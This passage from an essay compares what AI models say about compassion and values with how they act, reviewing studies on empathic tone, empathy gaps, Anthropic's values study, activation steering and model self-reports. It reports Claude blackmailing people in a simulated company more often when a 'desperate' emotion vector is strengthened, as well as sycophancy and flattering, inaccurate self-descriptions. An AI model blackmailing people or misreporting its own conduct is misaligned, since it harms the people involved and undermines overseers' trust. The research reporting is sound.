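The empathy scale mixes tone with decision. Its lowest point is "cold, no compromise or concern" and its highest is "warm, accommodating, clearly empathetic". Compromising and accommodating are decisions, and a company can communicate them in a cold email. This matters less within the game, because each scenario's goal largely fixes the decision, but it would matter if someone used the scale on a model that decides for itself.

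The lateness case separates the two more sharply. Here is an invented letter to the employee who looks after her father:

> I know how much you have been carrying since your father fell ill, and your customers often tell us how kind you are to them. I am so sorry to tell you that your employment will end on Friday.

And here is another:

> Start at ten from Monday until your father's care is sorted out. The warnings stay on file.

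Almost any measure of expressed empathy would rank the dismissal above the reprieve. The employee would presumably prefer the reprieve, because it lets her keep her job and her mornings with her father. The tone still matters to her, since the wording of the reprieve may make her afraid to ask for help again, and the wording of the dismissal may spare her some humiliation. A company that cares about its staff should want a kind letter and a considerate decision, but it has to check for each separately.

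A dismissal letter written on request also doesn't show what the model would have advised. To find out, the manager has to ask whether to dismiss the employee before asking for help with the letter.

### How much a warm tone reveals

When a person writes warmly, it can be reasonable to expect a mild decision, because people's tone varies and may vary with what they intend. Suppose that managers keep the employee in half of all cases, and that they write warmly in 70 per cent of the letters that keep somebody and 40 per cent of those that dismiss somebody. A reader who has seen only a warm opening line can then work out the chance of a reprieve:

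P(reprieve | warm) = 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.40) ≈ 0.64

Now suppose that a model also keeps the employee half the time, but writes warmly in 97 per cent of its reprieves and 95 per cent of its dismissals:

P(reprieve | warm) = 0.97 / (0.97 + 0.95) ≈ 0.51

The reader learns almost nothing from the warm opening. These numbers are invented, and HR Simulator cannot supply real ones because it largely fixes the decisions in advance. But its models wrote warmly nearly all the time, and warmth that common carries little information.

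At least one model had difficulty writing in any other way. Nguyen and colleagues told a version of Qwen 3 with 30 billion parameters to rewrite emails so that they would score 1 out of 7 on both empathy and formality. It failed until they showed it examples of cold, informal emails by people. They also measured the model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between at each step. Perplexity was about 2.4 on the model's own attempts at such emails and 39 on those by people, falling to 10.8 after the model had seen examples. This model's warmth is therefore hardly a response to the particular employee.

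A warm tone can also be the wrong choice. In the scenario about an investor's son who wants his job back after a costly failure, the researchers' guidelines count a very soft or apologetic tone as tactless because it plays down how serious the son's mistake was. A writer who always responds with sympathy will handle Dave's case better than this one.

### A pattern that readers like

Outside the workplace, human readers have repeatedly judged models' replies more empathic than people's. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan et al., 2026) cites two reviews in which AI replies were rated higher in 19 of 19 comparisons and in 13 of 15 studies. It also cites Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), who found the same even when the human writers were trained crisis responders. These results answer one objection to HR Simulator, because they show that human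 judges do like this style. But third parties who rate a reply for compassion are rating its text, and in most such studies the reply contains no decision that could hurt anyone.

Gueorguieva and colleagues tried to identify what readers were responding to. They defined ten "tactics" that an annotator can find in a text, including paraphrasing what the other person said, validating their feelings, giving advice, asking questions and sharing one's own similar experience. In their first study, three models and a group of people with a background in psychology replied to 101 Reddit posts that asked for support. The models' average empathy ratings ranged from 4.14 to 4.20, compared with 3.71 for the people.

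The models relied heavily on a few tactics. GPT-4 Turbo paraphrased in every reply, gave advice in 96 per cent and validated feelings in 90 per cent. Only 6 per cent of its replies included a question. None of the three models disclosed a personal experience, whereas people did in 17 per cent of their replies.

The order of the tactics was also predictable. The researchers gave each tactic a letter, so that a reply becomes a string of letters, and searched for patterns that fit as many strings as possible. The pattern they found begins like this:

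1. an optional expression of emotion, such as "I'm so sorry to hear that";
2. any mixture of paraphrasing and validation;
3. optionally, one more expression of emotion or a word of encouragement;
4. any mixture of advice, information and paraphrasing.

After that, it alternates between blocks of reassurance and more blocks like the fourth. In an invented reply to the employee, "I'm so sorry you're dealing with this" expresses emotion, "You can't leave until your father's carer arrives" paraphrases the employee's situation, and "anyone would feel torn" validates the employee's feelings. "You could ask for a later start" gives advice, and "many employers have a form for such requests" gives information. A similar reply about a lost dog would also fit the pattern.

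In a second study, the researchers tried the same pattern on newer models and on 1,000 top-rated comments by ordinary Reddit users. The table gives the share of replies that followed the full pattern or ended at the close of one of its earlier stages:

| Writers | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| People | 40.3% | 6.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, then GPT-4o | 83.2% | 68.9% |
| Llama 3.1, then Llama 3.3 | 85.1% | 82.9% |
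| Qwen2.5, then Qwen3 | 90.1% | 59.9% |

In the replies that fitted the pattern, it covered between 81 and 92 per cent of a model's tactics. The lower rates in the second study are fairer, because the researchers had developed the pattern on data from the first.

Reddit users differed from the models partly because they drew on their own lives. About 68 per cent of their comments disclosed a personal experience, which the pattern does not include. A comment that opens with "My mum had a stroke last year and I was late for months" departs from the pattern at the first step, even if the rest is conventional. Developers have good reasons to keep a model from inventing such experiences. People with a background in psychology fitted the pattern much more often than the Reddit users did, which suggests that training in how to give support also pushes people towards it.

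A predictable form does not make the replies bad, and the models fill it with details of the case. Gueorguieva and colleagues stress that they are describing the pattern, not condemning it, but they point out that a reply with the same structure for every kind of trouble to that extent fails to adapt to the situation. They connect this with sycophancy, citing Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), who found that training models to be warmer also made them more sycophantic. This is awkward for a manager, because a model that readily validates feelings may validate the manager's irritation with the late employee in one conversation and the employee's exhaustion in the next.

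### Understanding feelings and reporting them

Expressed empathy could rest on a good understanding of what another person feels. In *Heartificial Intelligence*, Williams and Rosman (2025) gave 11 models, most of them older or small, psychological tests of cognitive and affective empathy. They report that large models scored higher than people on cognitive empathy but much lower on affective empathy.

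Language models do well on tests of cognitive empathy, but how they compare with people is less clear-cut. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all got full marks on a test that involves explaining short stories about misunderstandings, white lies, persuasion and double bluffs, but the highest-scoring human group in the comparison was 46 British eight-year-olds. On a multiple-choice test about which emotion a situation would produce, GPT-4o scored 0.80, compared with 0.71 for a group of 118 psychology students. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.73 and 0.71, about level with the students.

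Pictures were harder for two of the three models. GPT-4o recognised emotions from people's eyes about as well as master's students, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged only 0.40 against their 0.67. Williams and Rosman ran the tests between June and November 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. They do show that some models could already infer feelings from a written description at least as well as students. A manager's message about a tired employee is a written description, so a model that gives harsh advice about her has probably still recognised that she is tired.

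Williams and Rosman tested the models for affective empathy with the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, which asks respondents how often they have certain feelings and reactions towards others. They told the models to answer as if evaluating their own emotional experiences. GPT-4o scored 14, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 12.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 12, while five of the other eight scored 0. Psychology students had averaged about 44.5.

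A score of 0 is stranger than it looks. In its standard form, the questionnaire has 16 statements, each scored from 0 ("never") to 4 ("always"). Eight of them describe a lack of empathy, such as being irritated when somebody cries, so the scorer reverses them. A respondent who has no feelings and therefore answers "never" throughout would get

8 × 0 + 8 × 4 = 32

A respondent would score 0 only by saying that it never feels concern for others and is always irritated or indifferent. Microsoft's Copilot, one of the models that scored 0, is unlikely to have described itself that way. More likely, the models declined to claim feelings and the researchers counted those answers as 0, or they added up the ratings without reversing those for negatively worded items. Either way, the gap between 14 and 44.5 does not measure how much less a model feels than a student.

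Even if the answers were scored correctly, they would still be self-reports. A student who reports that other people's distress upsets her is presumably describing something she has experienced, though Williams and Rosman note that self-reports are imperfect evidence even for people. A model's self-reports depend on its training, and a model that has learned to deny having feelings will score low. In an older exercise with MoralDNA, a questionnaire about ethical values, a chatbot produced a description of compassion as part of its nature. That description and the low scores are the same kind of evidence, and neither settles whether there is any feeling behind the text. Researchers who look for representations of emotion inside a model at least avoid relying on self-reports.

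Williams and Rosman see an advantage in combining high cognitive empathy with low affective empathy, because it would allow consistent support without emotional fatigue or bias. The absence of fatigue is plausible, but one experiment found a bias in how models read other people's feelings.

### Stronger feelings for one's own group

People tend to empathise less with members of other groups. *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups* (Hou, Daumé and Rudinger, 2025) tested whether models reproduce this. The researchers gave a model a persona, such as "a white person", and a short account of an event that made somebody else feel a particular emotion, such as sadness at being turned down for dozens of jobs. The model had to rate the emotion's strength from 0 to 100. The researchers used 6,050 events and varied the race or ethnicity, nationality or religion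 of both the persona and the person in the story.

The measure of bias, δ, is the average estimate when the two belong to the same group minus the average when they do not, in standard deviations of the averages for all the pairings. These are the results with the simplest prompt:

| Model | Race or ethnicity | Nationality | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.73 | 2.40 | 1.97 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 1.16 | 1.09 | 1.26 |
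| Mistral 7B | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.66 | 0.33 | −0.19 |

For Llama 3.1 8B, the standard deviation for race and ethnicity was 15.37 points, so a δ of 1.73 is a gap of about 27 points out of 100. When the researchers retold the events in the third person, the gap shrank to about 13 points (1.62 × 7.80). It grew when they told the model more strictly to stay in character. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B showed little bias, and on religion it usually leaned slightly the other way, so the finding may not carry over to today's leading models.

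The models added the bias themselves, since the prompt gave only the character's group and did not describe the character as prejudiced. It could be argued that they were only playing their parts, and that a realistic white or Muslim character would have such a bias. But the models were asked how strongly the other person felt, and the answer does not depend on who is asking.

This finding is relevant to models' stated values, but it doesn't establish a value-action gap, because Hou and colleagues did not ask the models whether everyone's suffering matters equally. Most models would presumably have agreed that it does. They also treat the estimates only as a proxy for empathy. Still, companies do give their assistants identities. An HR assistant told to answer as a manager from one country might underestimate the strain on an employee from another, then express sympathy in the usual warm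 terms. Someone reading the message would notice nothing wrong. The company could test for this bias by changing only the nationalities in the prompt and comparing both the estimates and the decisions.

### People who feel it and do not show it

The empathy people report can differ from the empathy they express, as it can in language models. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, asked 968 Americans how empathic they were, then had each offer support in three written conversations. A language model played the person in trouble, such as someone who had lost a job or missed out on a promotion.

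An LLM judge scored the participants on six behaviours. Encouraging the other person to say more, validating feelings and showing understanding counted in their favour. Unsolicited advice, turning the conversation to oneself and dismissing emotions counted against them. Self-reported empathy accounted for between 0.0 and 0.4 per cent of the variation in these scores, equivalent to a correlation of at most 0.06.

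With so many participants, this result is much more informative than a weak correlation among 16 models. The 95 per cent interval, calculated as it was for those models, is about 0.00 to 0.13, which rules out even a moderate relationship between these two measures. The participants were no better at judging their own performance. After their conversations, 87 per cent said that they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but the judge rated only 9 per cent as having done so effectively.

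The scores seem to reflect something people care about. When 150 other people chose the more empathic of two conversations, they picked the one with the higher score 73 per cent of the time if the scores were 5 points apart, and 93 per cent if they were 10 apart. A weakness is that the participants were comforting a program. Somebody who feels a great deal for her friends may not try hard to comfort a chatbot about an invented job loss, even though 91 per cent of participants found the troubles realistic. The relationship might be stronger among people comforting someone they know.

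Kumar and colleagues conclude that expressing empathy is a skill separate from feeling it, and their training experiment supports this. Feedback from an AI coach raised participants' scores by about one standard deviation, although the coach did not try to change what they felt. Training on human feedback presumably has a similar effect on a model, which can get better at validation and paraphrasing without acquiring anything that could be called compassion.

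The comparison is also limited because there is no equivalent figure for models. Kumar and colleagues compared many people, each with one level of self-reported empathy, while Williams and Rosman gave models a questionnaire but did not score the same models' replies to anyone in distress. The human result does rule out holding models to a standard that people don't meet. An employee cannot infer from a clumsy email that her manager doesn't care, or from a model's graceful email that the model does.

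Researchers have not settled which wording counts as empathic. Kumar and colleagues give lower scores for unsolicited advice, but the well-liked replies in the study by Gueorguieva and colleagues contained a lot of advice. The Reddit users may have wanted advice, while the people in the invented conversations mainly wanted to be heard. An employee who has just told her manager about her father could want either.

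### Who the letter comes from

Readers react to the source of a message as well as to its words. Gueorguieva and colleagues report that people find a reply less empathic if they believe an AI wrote it, regardless of who actually did. Kumar and colleagues similarly describe recipients feeling less heard when a message is attributed to an AI than when a comparable one is attributed to a human. People therefore prefer models' replies but also prefer human senders, and blind ratings measure only the first preference.

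Workers likewise prefer a human manager to an AI one even when both send the same message. This preference may be reasonable. Kind words from a human manager can be a sign that she has spent time on the case and might speak up for the employee later, but they are a weaker sign of either when they come from a program that writes kindly to everyone.

A manager who signs a letter that a model wrote benefits from both preferences as long as the employee doesn't know. If she finds out, she may reasonably wonder how much thought the manager gave the decision too. She can't find that out from the letter, and would learn more by asking whether anyone had considered a later start and why it was rejected.

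## Evidence from real conversations and from inside the models

In all the studies described so far, researchers chose the questions that the models answered. Anthropic has studied its users' conversations to find out what values a model expresses in ordinary use. Researchers have also measured and altered the computations inside models to find out what produces those expressions.

### Values in ordinary use

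In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) began with 700,000 anonymised conversations from one week of February 2025, 91 per cent of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used a language model to remove conversations in which Claude relied mainly on facts, leaving 308,210. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then gave each conversation short labels for the values in Claude's replies.

A value here is any consideration about what is good or right that seems to influence a reply, whether Claude states it or only implies it. If a user complains that their job doesn't match their role, Claude's suggestion to reshape the role might be labelled "personal agency", while a suggestion to use the situation to learn new skills might be labelled "professional growth". Most labels therefore describe how Claude handles a request rather than what it says about itself.

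The result was a list of 3,307 values, which Zhang and colleagues later used to stress-test OpenAI's models. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4 per cent of conversations), professionalism (22.9), transparency (17.4), clarity (16.6) and thoroughness (14.3). The other five in the top ten, including efficiency and accuracy, each appeared in 5 to 7 per cent.

Care and fairness, which most models rate highest on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, are not among the ten most common labels. The questionnaire measures how important a value is, while the label counts show how often it comes up, so this difference is hardly a value-action gap. A firefighter may care more about saving lives than about tidiness and still spend most of the week cleaning equipment. The labels are also narrow, so concern for others is split between "patient wellbeing", "child safety", "elderly welfare" and many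 more.

### The task and the user

Many values depended on the task. Claude disproportionately expressed "healthy boundaries" when giving relationship advice, "historical accuracy" when discussing controversial events and "human agency" when discussing the ethics of technology. For each pair of value and task, Huang and colleagues compared the observed number of conversations, O, with the number expected if the two were unrelated, E:

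r = (O − E) / √(E × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the overall shares of that value and that task. An r above 4.33 counts as significant, and historical accuracy had an r of 24.55 for controversial events. The researchers treat a higher r as a stronger association, but r also grows with the number of conversations. If p₁ and p₂ are small, an r of 24.55 could mean 345 conversations where 100 were expected, which is more than triple, or 12,455 where 10,000 were expected, which is about a quarter more.

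Claude's values also depended on the user's. It supported the user's values in 42.7 per cent of all conversations, reframed them in 6.6 per cent and resisted them in 5.4 per cent. In conversations where there were user values to respond to, it supported them about two-thirds of the time. Strong resistance came mostly when users wanted harmful or unethical content.

In about a fifth of the supportive conversations where the user expressed a value, Claude expressed the same one. The researchers leave open whether this is an appropriate response to the user or sycophancy. In the lateness case, a manager who stresses consistency may get advice that stresses it too.

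### The developer's own verdict

Anthropic presents the study partly as a check on whether its training worked. Huang and colleagues report that many of the labels fit the company's aim of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. They match "accessibility" to helpfulness, for example, and "historical accuracy" to honesty. They conclude that Claude generally behaves as intended.

This is a lenient test, because almost any decent value fits under one of those three headings. A label also doesn't show that Claude lived up to the value, since Claude can stress historical accuracy and still get a date wrong.

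The exceptions are more informative, and a questionnaire would not have found them. Labels such as "dominance" and "amorality" were rare, and most appeared in about 0.01 per cent of conversations, or roughly 30. The researchers suspected that some users in these conversations had found ways around Claude's safeguards, and passed the cases to Anthropic's safety teams.

Anthropic was studying its own product, and a Claude model did the labelling. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may be more likely to label values as helpfulness because its training emphasised it. Human reviewers judged 98.8 per cent of the extracted values accurate, but accepting a suggested label is easier than choosing one, and "helpfulness" is hard to reject for almost any reply from an assistant. A better check would be to have another company's model label a sample. The study also didn't ask Claude to rank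 its values, so it compares Claude's conduct only with the values its developer has stated.

Anthropic repeated the exercise with newer models. According to The Decoder, the new study covers 309,815 conversations from two weeks in May 2026, split evenly across three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and 20 languages. The even split helps with comparisons but makes the sample less typical of what users see. The researchers grouped the values into 339 broader ones and looked for those that tended to occur together.

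Anthropic summarises the patterns as four axes: deference versus caution, warmth versus rigour, depth versus brevity, and candour versus execution. It uses them to compare models with one another, and to compare Claude's replies in English with its replies in Arabic. It hopes eventually to use the method to connect such differences to particular training decisions. The axes describe how values cluster across replies, so a single reply can still be both warm and rigorous.

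### Finding a direction for care

Conversations show which values a model expresses, but not what inside it produces them. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues looked for the moral foundations in the computations of seven open models, each in two versions, before and after its training as an assistant. A model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers for every token, called an activation. The researchers computed a "direction" for each foundation in four steps:

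1. They collected about 200 one-sentence vignettes for each foundation, and as many about breaches of mere convention. GPT-5 mini wrote most of them in the style of the Moral Foundations Vignettes, and human experts checked them.
2. They ran each vignette through the model and recorded the activation at its last token, layer by layer.
3. They averaged the activations for one foundation, such as care, and subtracted the average for the contrasting vignettes.
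4. They scaled the result to a length of 1.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers. If the care vignettes average (3, 5) and the contrasting ones average (0, 1), the difference is (3, 4). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives the care direction, (0.6, 0.8). A new text with the activation (2, 4) has a care score of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4.

Yu and colleagues tested whether the directions worked on ordinary writing by scoring Reddit posts that people had already labelled by foundation. The models were given only the posts. In every model without assistant training, posts about a foundation tended to score higher on that foundation's direction than posts with no moral content.

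The separation on Reddit is modest, although the researchers call the foundations "highly separable". One of their measures is the chance that a randomly chosen post about a foundation scores higher than a randomly chosen non-moral one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The median across these seven models ranged from 56 per cent for loyalty to 61 per cent for authority. These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from whichever layer separated the posts most.

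The directions also don't fit Moral Foundations Theory neatly. The theory pairs care with fairness, but in 12 of the 14 versions fairness was closer to authority than to care. Loyalty and authority were barely distinguishable in all 14.

The directions were already there before assistant training, when a model can continue a bully's speech as readily as a kind person's. A direction for care therefore shows that a model can tell care from other subjects, not that it gives care priority. The researchers found support for this reading when they used a sparse autoencoder to break activations into narrower features and had GPT-5.1 describe the texts that triggered each one. Some care features responded to descriptions of terrible suffering. But one "authority" feature responded to mentions of assistant professors and another to polite expert advice, for example about clutter, neither of which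 has much to do with whether people should obey their superiors.

### Strengthening the direction

Yu and colleagues then "steered" the models by adding a multiple of a direction to the activation while a model processed a question:

new activation = old activation + ρ × r × direction

Here r is the typical length of an activation at that layer, and ρ is the strength of the push, from −0.20 to 0.20. A positive ρ strengthens the foundation and a negative ρ weakens it.

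They gave the steered models the MFQ-2, and in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the matching score rose and fell almost in a straight line with ρ. This is less impressive than it sounds, because they tried every layer and kept the one with the steepest acceptable response. The effects were also small in some models. These are the changes in score at ρ = 0.20, on a scale from 1 to 5, calculated from the slopes they report:

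| Model | Before assistant training | After assistant training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 | 0.52 |

Assistant training had the opposite effect on the Qwen models, making them harder to steer. The slopes cover only the matching foundation, so a direction that made a model agree with every statement could also pass this test.

A second experiment deals with that problem better. The researchers computed a direction from authority to care and gave the models a short version of Schwartz's values questionnaire. They subtracted each model's average rating to cancel out any general tendency to agree. Pushing towards care should raise universalism and benevolence and lower tradition and conformity. Across these four values and two composite scores, 76 per cent of the changes matched the prediction, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. However, the composites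 partly repeat the single values, and some changes were close to zero. On a question about political views, only four of the 14 versions moved in the predicted liberal direction.

Steering did little damage to the models' general abilities. In the 11 versions tested at these strengths, accuracy on 2,000 questions from a broad knowledge test fell by at most 2.25 percentage points. The questionnaire scores are therefore unlikely to have changed because the models had stopped working. But the study tested moral judgement only with questionnaires, not by asking the models for advice.

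### Testing for a shared cause

The same internal representation may produce both a model's statement that compassion matters and its advice to keep the employee who was late. Or the model may have learned the two separately, the first from descriptions of kind assistants and the second from management advice. Steering could help distinguish these explanations because it doesn't change the prompt, unlike the one-line instructions that Abdulhai and colleagues used.

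A positive result might look like this, with invented numbers. Strengthening the care direction raises a model's care score from 4.0 to 4.3. In 1,000 cases where an employee is late because of a sick parent, recommendations to keep her rise from 500 to 600. In 1,000 matching cases where she is late because of nights out, they rise only from 500 to 510. A random direction of the same length changes none of these figures. The care direction would then affect the model's advice as well as its stated values, and would do so by giving more weight to hardship rather than by making the model lenient with everyone.

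If the care score moved as before but the advice stayed the same at every layer where the score moves, that would be evidence against a shared cause. The researchers would also have to find another direction that does change the advice, since otherwise the advice might just be hard to steer. They would need many cases too. With 100 separate cases in each condition and about half the employees kept, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points, so they could easily miss a real effect of 10 points.

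Even a positive result would show only that artificially strengthening the care direction can influence both answers. To learn whether the direction normally influences them, researchers could check whether the unmodified model gives milder advice when the direction is more active.

### Emotion concepts in Claude

The closest existing evidence concerns emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, an Anthropic study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over the stories about it, subtracted the average over all the emotions, and then removed patterns that were prominent in neutral text. They call each resulting direction an emotion vector.

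The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user says they took a certain dose of Tylenol for back pain. Raising only the dose, from a safe amount to a dangerous one, changed how active the vectors were.

The researchers also measured the vectors just before Claude replied to 12 emotional messages, including one about a colleague who was promoted after stealing credit for a project. The "loving" vector was active every time, which they consider consistent with a tendency to reply empathetically. Expressed empathy may therefore have an identifiable source inside the model. But the vector was active for happy news, such as a baby's first steps, as well as sad news, such as a dog's death. Because all the messages were emotional, the test also can't show whether the vector would be less active for an unemotional question, such as one about a spreadsheet.

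Steering with the vectors changed Claude's stated preferences. The researchers asked it to choose between pairs of 64 activities and gave each activity an Elo rating. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Strengthening the "blissful" vector while Claude read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and strengthening the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that Claude had chosen over another half the time would be chosen about 77 per cent of the time after the increase and 15 per cent after the decrease.

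The vectors also affected Claude's behaviour. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) recounts that strengthening "desperate" and suppressing "calm" raised the rate at which Claude resorted to blackmail in a simulated company from 22 to 72 per cent, while steering the other way reduced it to zero. Emotion vectors can therefore influence both which activities Claude says it prefers and whether it blackmails someone in a simulation. Because those choices concern different things, the two results don't show that one vector changes a stated value and the matching behaviour together.

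Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on people under the influence of an emotion and arise from internal representations of emotion concepts. They write that functional emotions "do not imply that LLMs have any subjective experience of emotions" and may work quite differently from human ones. They also found no sign of a lasting emotional state in Claude's activations. The emotion vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that point, which may be the user's or a story character's.

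Whether these count as emotions is contentious. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that even successful steering doesn't show that an emotion belongs to the model, because a model uses concepts of emotion to predict text. For example, it needs some representation of desperation to continue a novel about a desperate man, and strengthening that representation would make it write more desperate text. To show that a model has an emotion of its own, researchers would need to find internal structure that tracks the model's own history and circumstances, and that the human emotion concepts in its training text don't fully explain.

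## Inferring a disposition from text

Whether an emotion belongs to a model or only to the text it predicts is one case of a wider problem. A manager who reads that a model values compassion, and so expects considerate advice about her late employee, is inferring a disposition from text. Her inference has four premises:

1. The model says that it values compassion.
2. That statement reports something about the model.
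3. What it reports is stable.
4. What it reports governs what the model does.

If all four are true, the model will tend to give weight to the employee's hardship. Anyone can check the first by asking the model, so the dispute is about the other three.

A disposition is a tendency across a range of circumstances, so one harsh answer does not show that a model lacks compassion. A fragile glass wrapped in foam is still fragile, even if it survives a fall. Similarly, a compassionate model might recommend dismissal because its system prompt requires it to apply the attendance rule strictly. The conclusion that a model is compassionate can also be true when a premise is false. A model may give considerate advice but describe itself as compassionate only because it was trained on text that describes it that way. Objections to the premises therefore weaken the manager's reasons for trusting the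 model, but they don't show that the model is callous.

### Whether the statement is about the model

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a chatbot's statements belong to a character. The model continues a text that begins by describing a helpful assistant, so when a user asks about values, it produces what such an assistant would probably say. They compare this to a game in which the chatbot thinks of an object and the user asks yes-or-no questions to guess it. A human player would pick an object at the start, but the chatbot only produces answers that fit the earlier ones, so it may name a different object if the user regenerates the final answer. In their view it is "role-play all the way down", with no authentic voice behind the characters.

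However, they were writing mainly about models before assistant training, and that training makes one character much more likely than the others. A hotel can rely on a receptionist whose politeness is an act if she is polite to every guest. Similarly, the manager can rely on a compassionate character if it gives compassionate advice as well as describing itself kindly. Role-play is a problem for the manager if the character changes between the question about values and the question about the employee.

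Models also give answers that make them look good. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models a 100-item test of the Big Five personality traits in batches of different sizes, each in a new conversation. When GPT-4 received 20 items at a time instead of one, its agreeableness score rose from 3.64 to 4.41 out of 5 and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Across the five traits, the average shift towards the desirable end was 1.20 human standard deviations. Given only five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognised that they came from a personality test more than 90 per cent of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality test had about the same effect as giving it five items at once.

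A model's flattering answers about itself may be true. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports that GPT-5 averages 4.27 on agreeableness, compared with 3.66 for people, and a program that consistently answers politely may well be more agreeable than most people. But GPT-4 gave two different sets of answers to the same items, so at least one set must be inaccurate. Abdulhai and colleagues and Costa and colleagues gave models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire one item at a time, which should have limited the bias toward flattering answers. It may not have removed the bias, since a model could recognise even a single statement about compassion as a test item.

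Some of a model's statements about itself do seem to reflect its behaviour. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of a tendency, such as taking risks, without ever describing it, and the models could then describe it themselves. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated this with a small Gemma model trained to make risky economic decisions, such as preferring a 50 per cent chance of a large reward to a smaller certain one. The model described itself correctly every time it was asked questions such as whether it preferred risk or safety. A Qwen model trained to write insecure code described itself correctly 85 per cent of the time.

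A sceptic could reply that training a model to choose risky options also makes the word "risk" a more likely answer, with no self-knowledge involved. This explanation works less well for the experiment of Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*. They invented 100 characters, each of whom chooses between two options with five attributes. "Macbeth", for example, chooses between flats that differ in ceiling height, natural light and so on. Each character has a random weight between −100 and 100 for every attribute and picks the option with the higher score:

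score = Σ (weight of attribute × value of attribute)

Researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character without showing them the weights behind those choices. They then estimated the weights behind the models' new choices and, in separate conversations, asked the models what weights they were using. The reported and estimated weights had a correlation of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Without this training, the same models gave answers that were almost unrelated to those estimated weights (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense about flats can't explain the result. Training on accurate reports for half the characters raised the correlations for the other half to about 0.75.

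These experiments show that a model can accurately describe a tendency it was trained to have, even when the training included no descriptions of that tendency. Anthropic, however, trains Claude partly on texts about Claude's own values, so the experiments don't show that an assistant's statement about compassion describes a trained tendency rather than repeating such texts.

Training can also widen the gap between how a model behaves and how it describes its behaviour. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) reports on training a model to leave certain ingredients out of dishes. Compliance rose from 4 to 90 per cent, but when asked to list its constraints, the model named an average of 0.16 of the five, down from 0.48 before training. Other self-reports predicted the model's behaviour better than the researchers' measurements of its internal activity did, so it still had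 some access to what it had learned.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models' self-descriptions are specific to the model giving them. They studied 12 model configurations, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, on nine tests of behaviour such as sycophancy, discrimination and lying under pressure. For sycophancy, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, separately for each academic subject. They then asked the model to predict those rates. These are the average correlations between predicted and measured rates:

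| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, shown the exact questions | 0.28 |
| The average behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

Asking models about "you" produced no more accurate predictions than asking about AI agents in general. When the models saw the exact questions, their predictions about themselves fitted their own behaviour at 0.27 and other models' behaviour at 0.25. The word "you" mainly made the predictions more flattering. Models given only a description predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

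The figure of 0.04 slightly understates how well the models predict their own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar counted a correlation as zero when a model gave the same answer for every situation, as some did by denying that they would ever misbehave. When the models only had to say which of two situations would produce more of the behaviour, the correlation was 0.22. The tests are mostly about misconduct, so self-descriptions might work better for advice about staff. The newest models may also have a small advantage, although the study found none.

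If the pattern holds for compassion, a manager who asks a model about its values mostly gets a somewhat flattering description of how assistants in general behave. That could help her decide whether to use an assistant, but not which one to choose.

### Whether what it reports is stable

A preference that changes with the labels on the answer options can hardly be called a value. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated a study by Takemoto in which models decide whom a driverless car with failed brakes should spare. They replicated its results for Llama 2 7B using 50,000 scenarios. When they changed the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", almost all of the model's measured preferences reversed, including those about age, sex and the number of people saved.

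The reversal shows that there were few real preferences to begin with. After the change, the model nearly always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer. A habit of choosing one label can look like a moral preference because the original study distributed the characters unevenly between the labels. For example, if the second option spares the younger group in 60 per cent of scenarios, a model that always picks the second option will seem to favour the young, even if it ignores age. When Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios, some models no longer showed significant preferences on several attributes.

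Llama 2 7B is a small model from 2023, and a modern assistant would probably do better. Oh and Demberg also found that models were accurate under all the wordings when a scenario involved no real dilemma, and that the labels mattered when the moral considerations conflicted.

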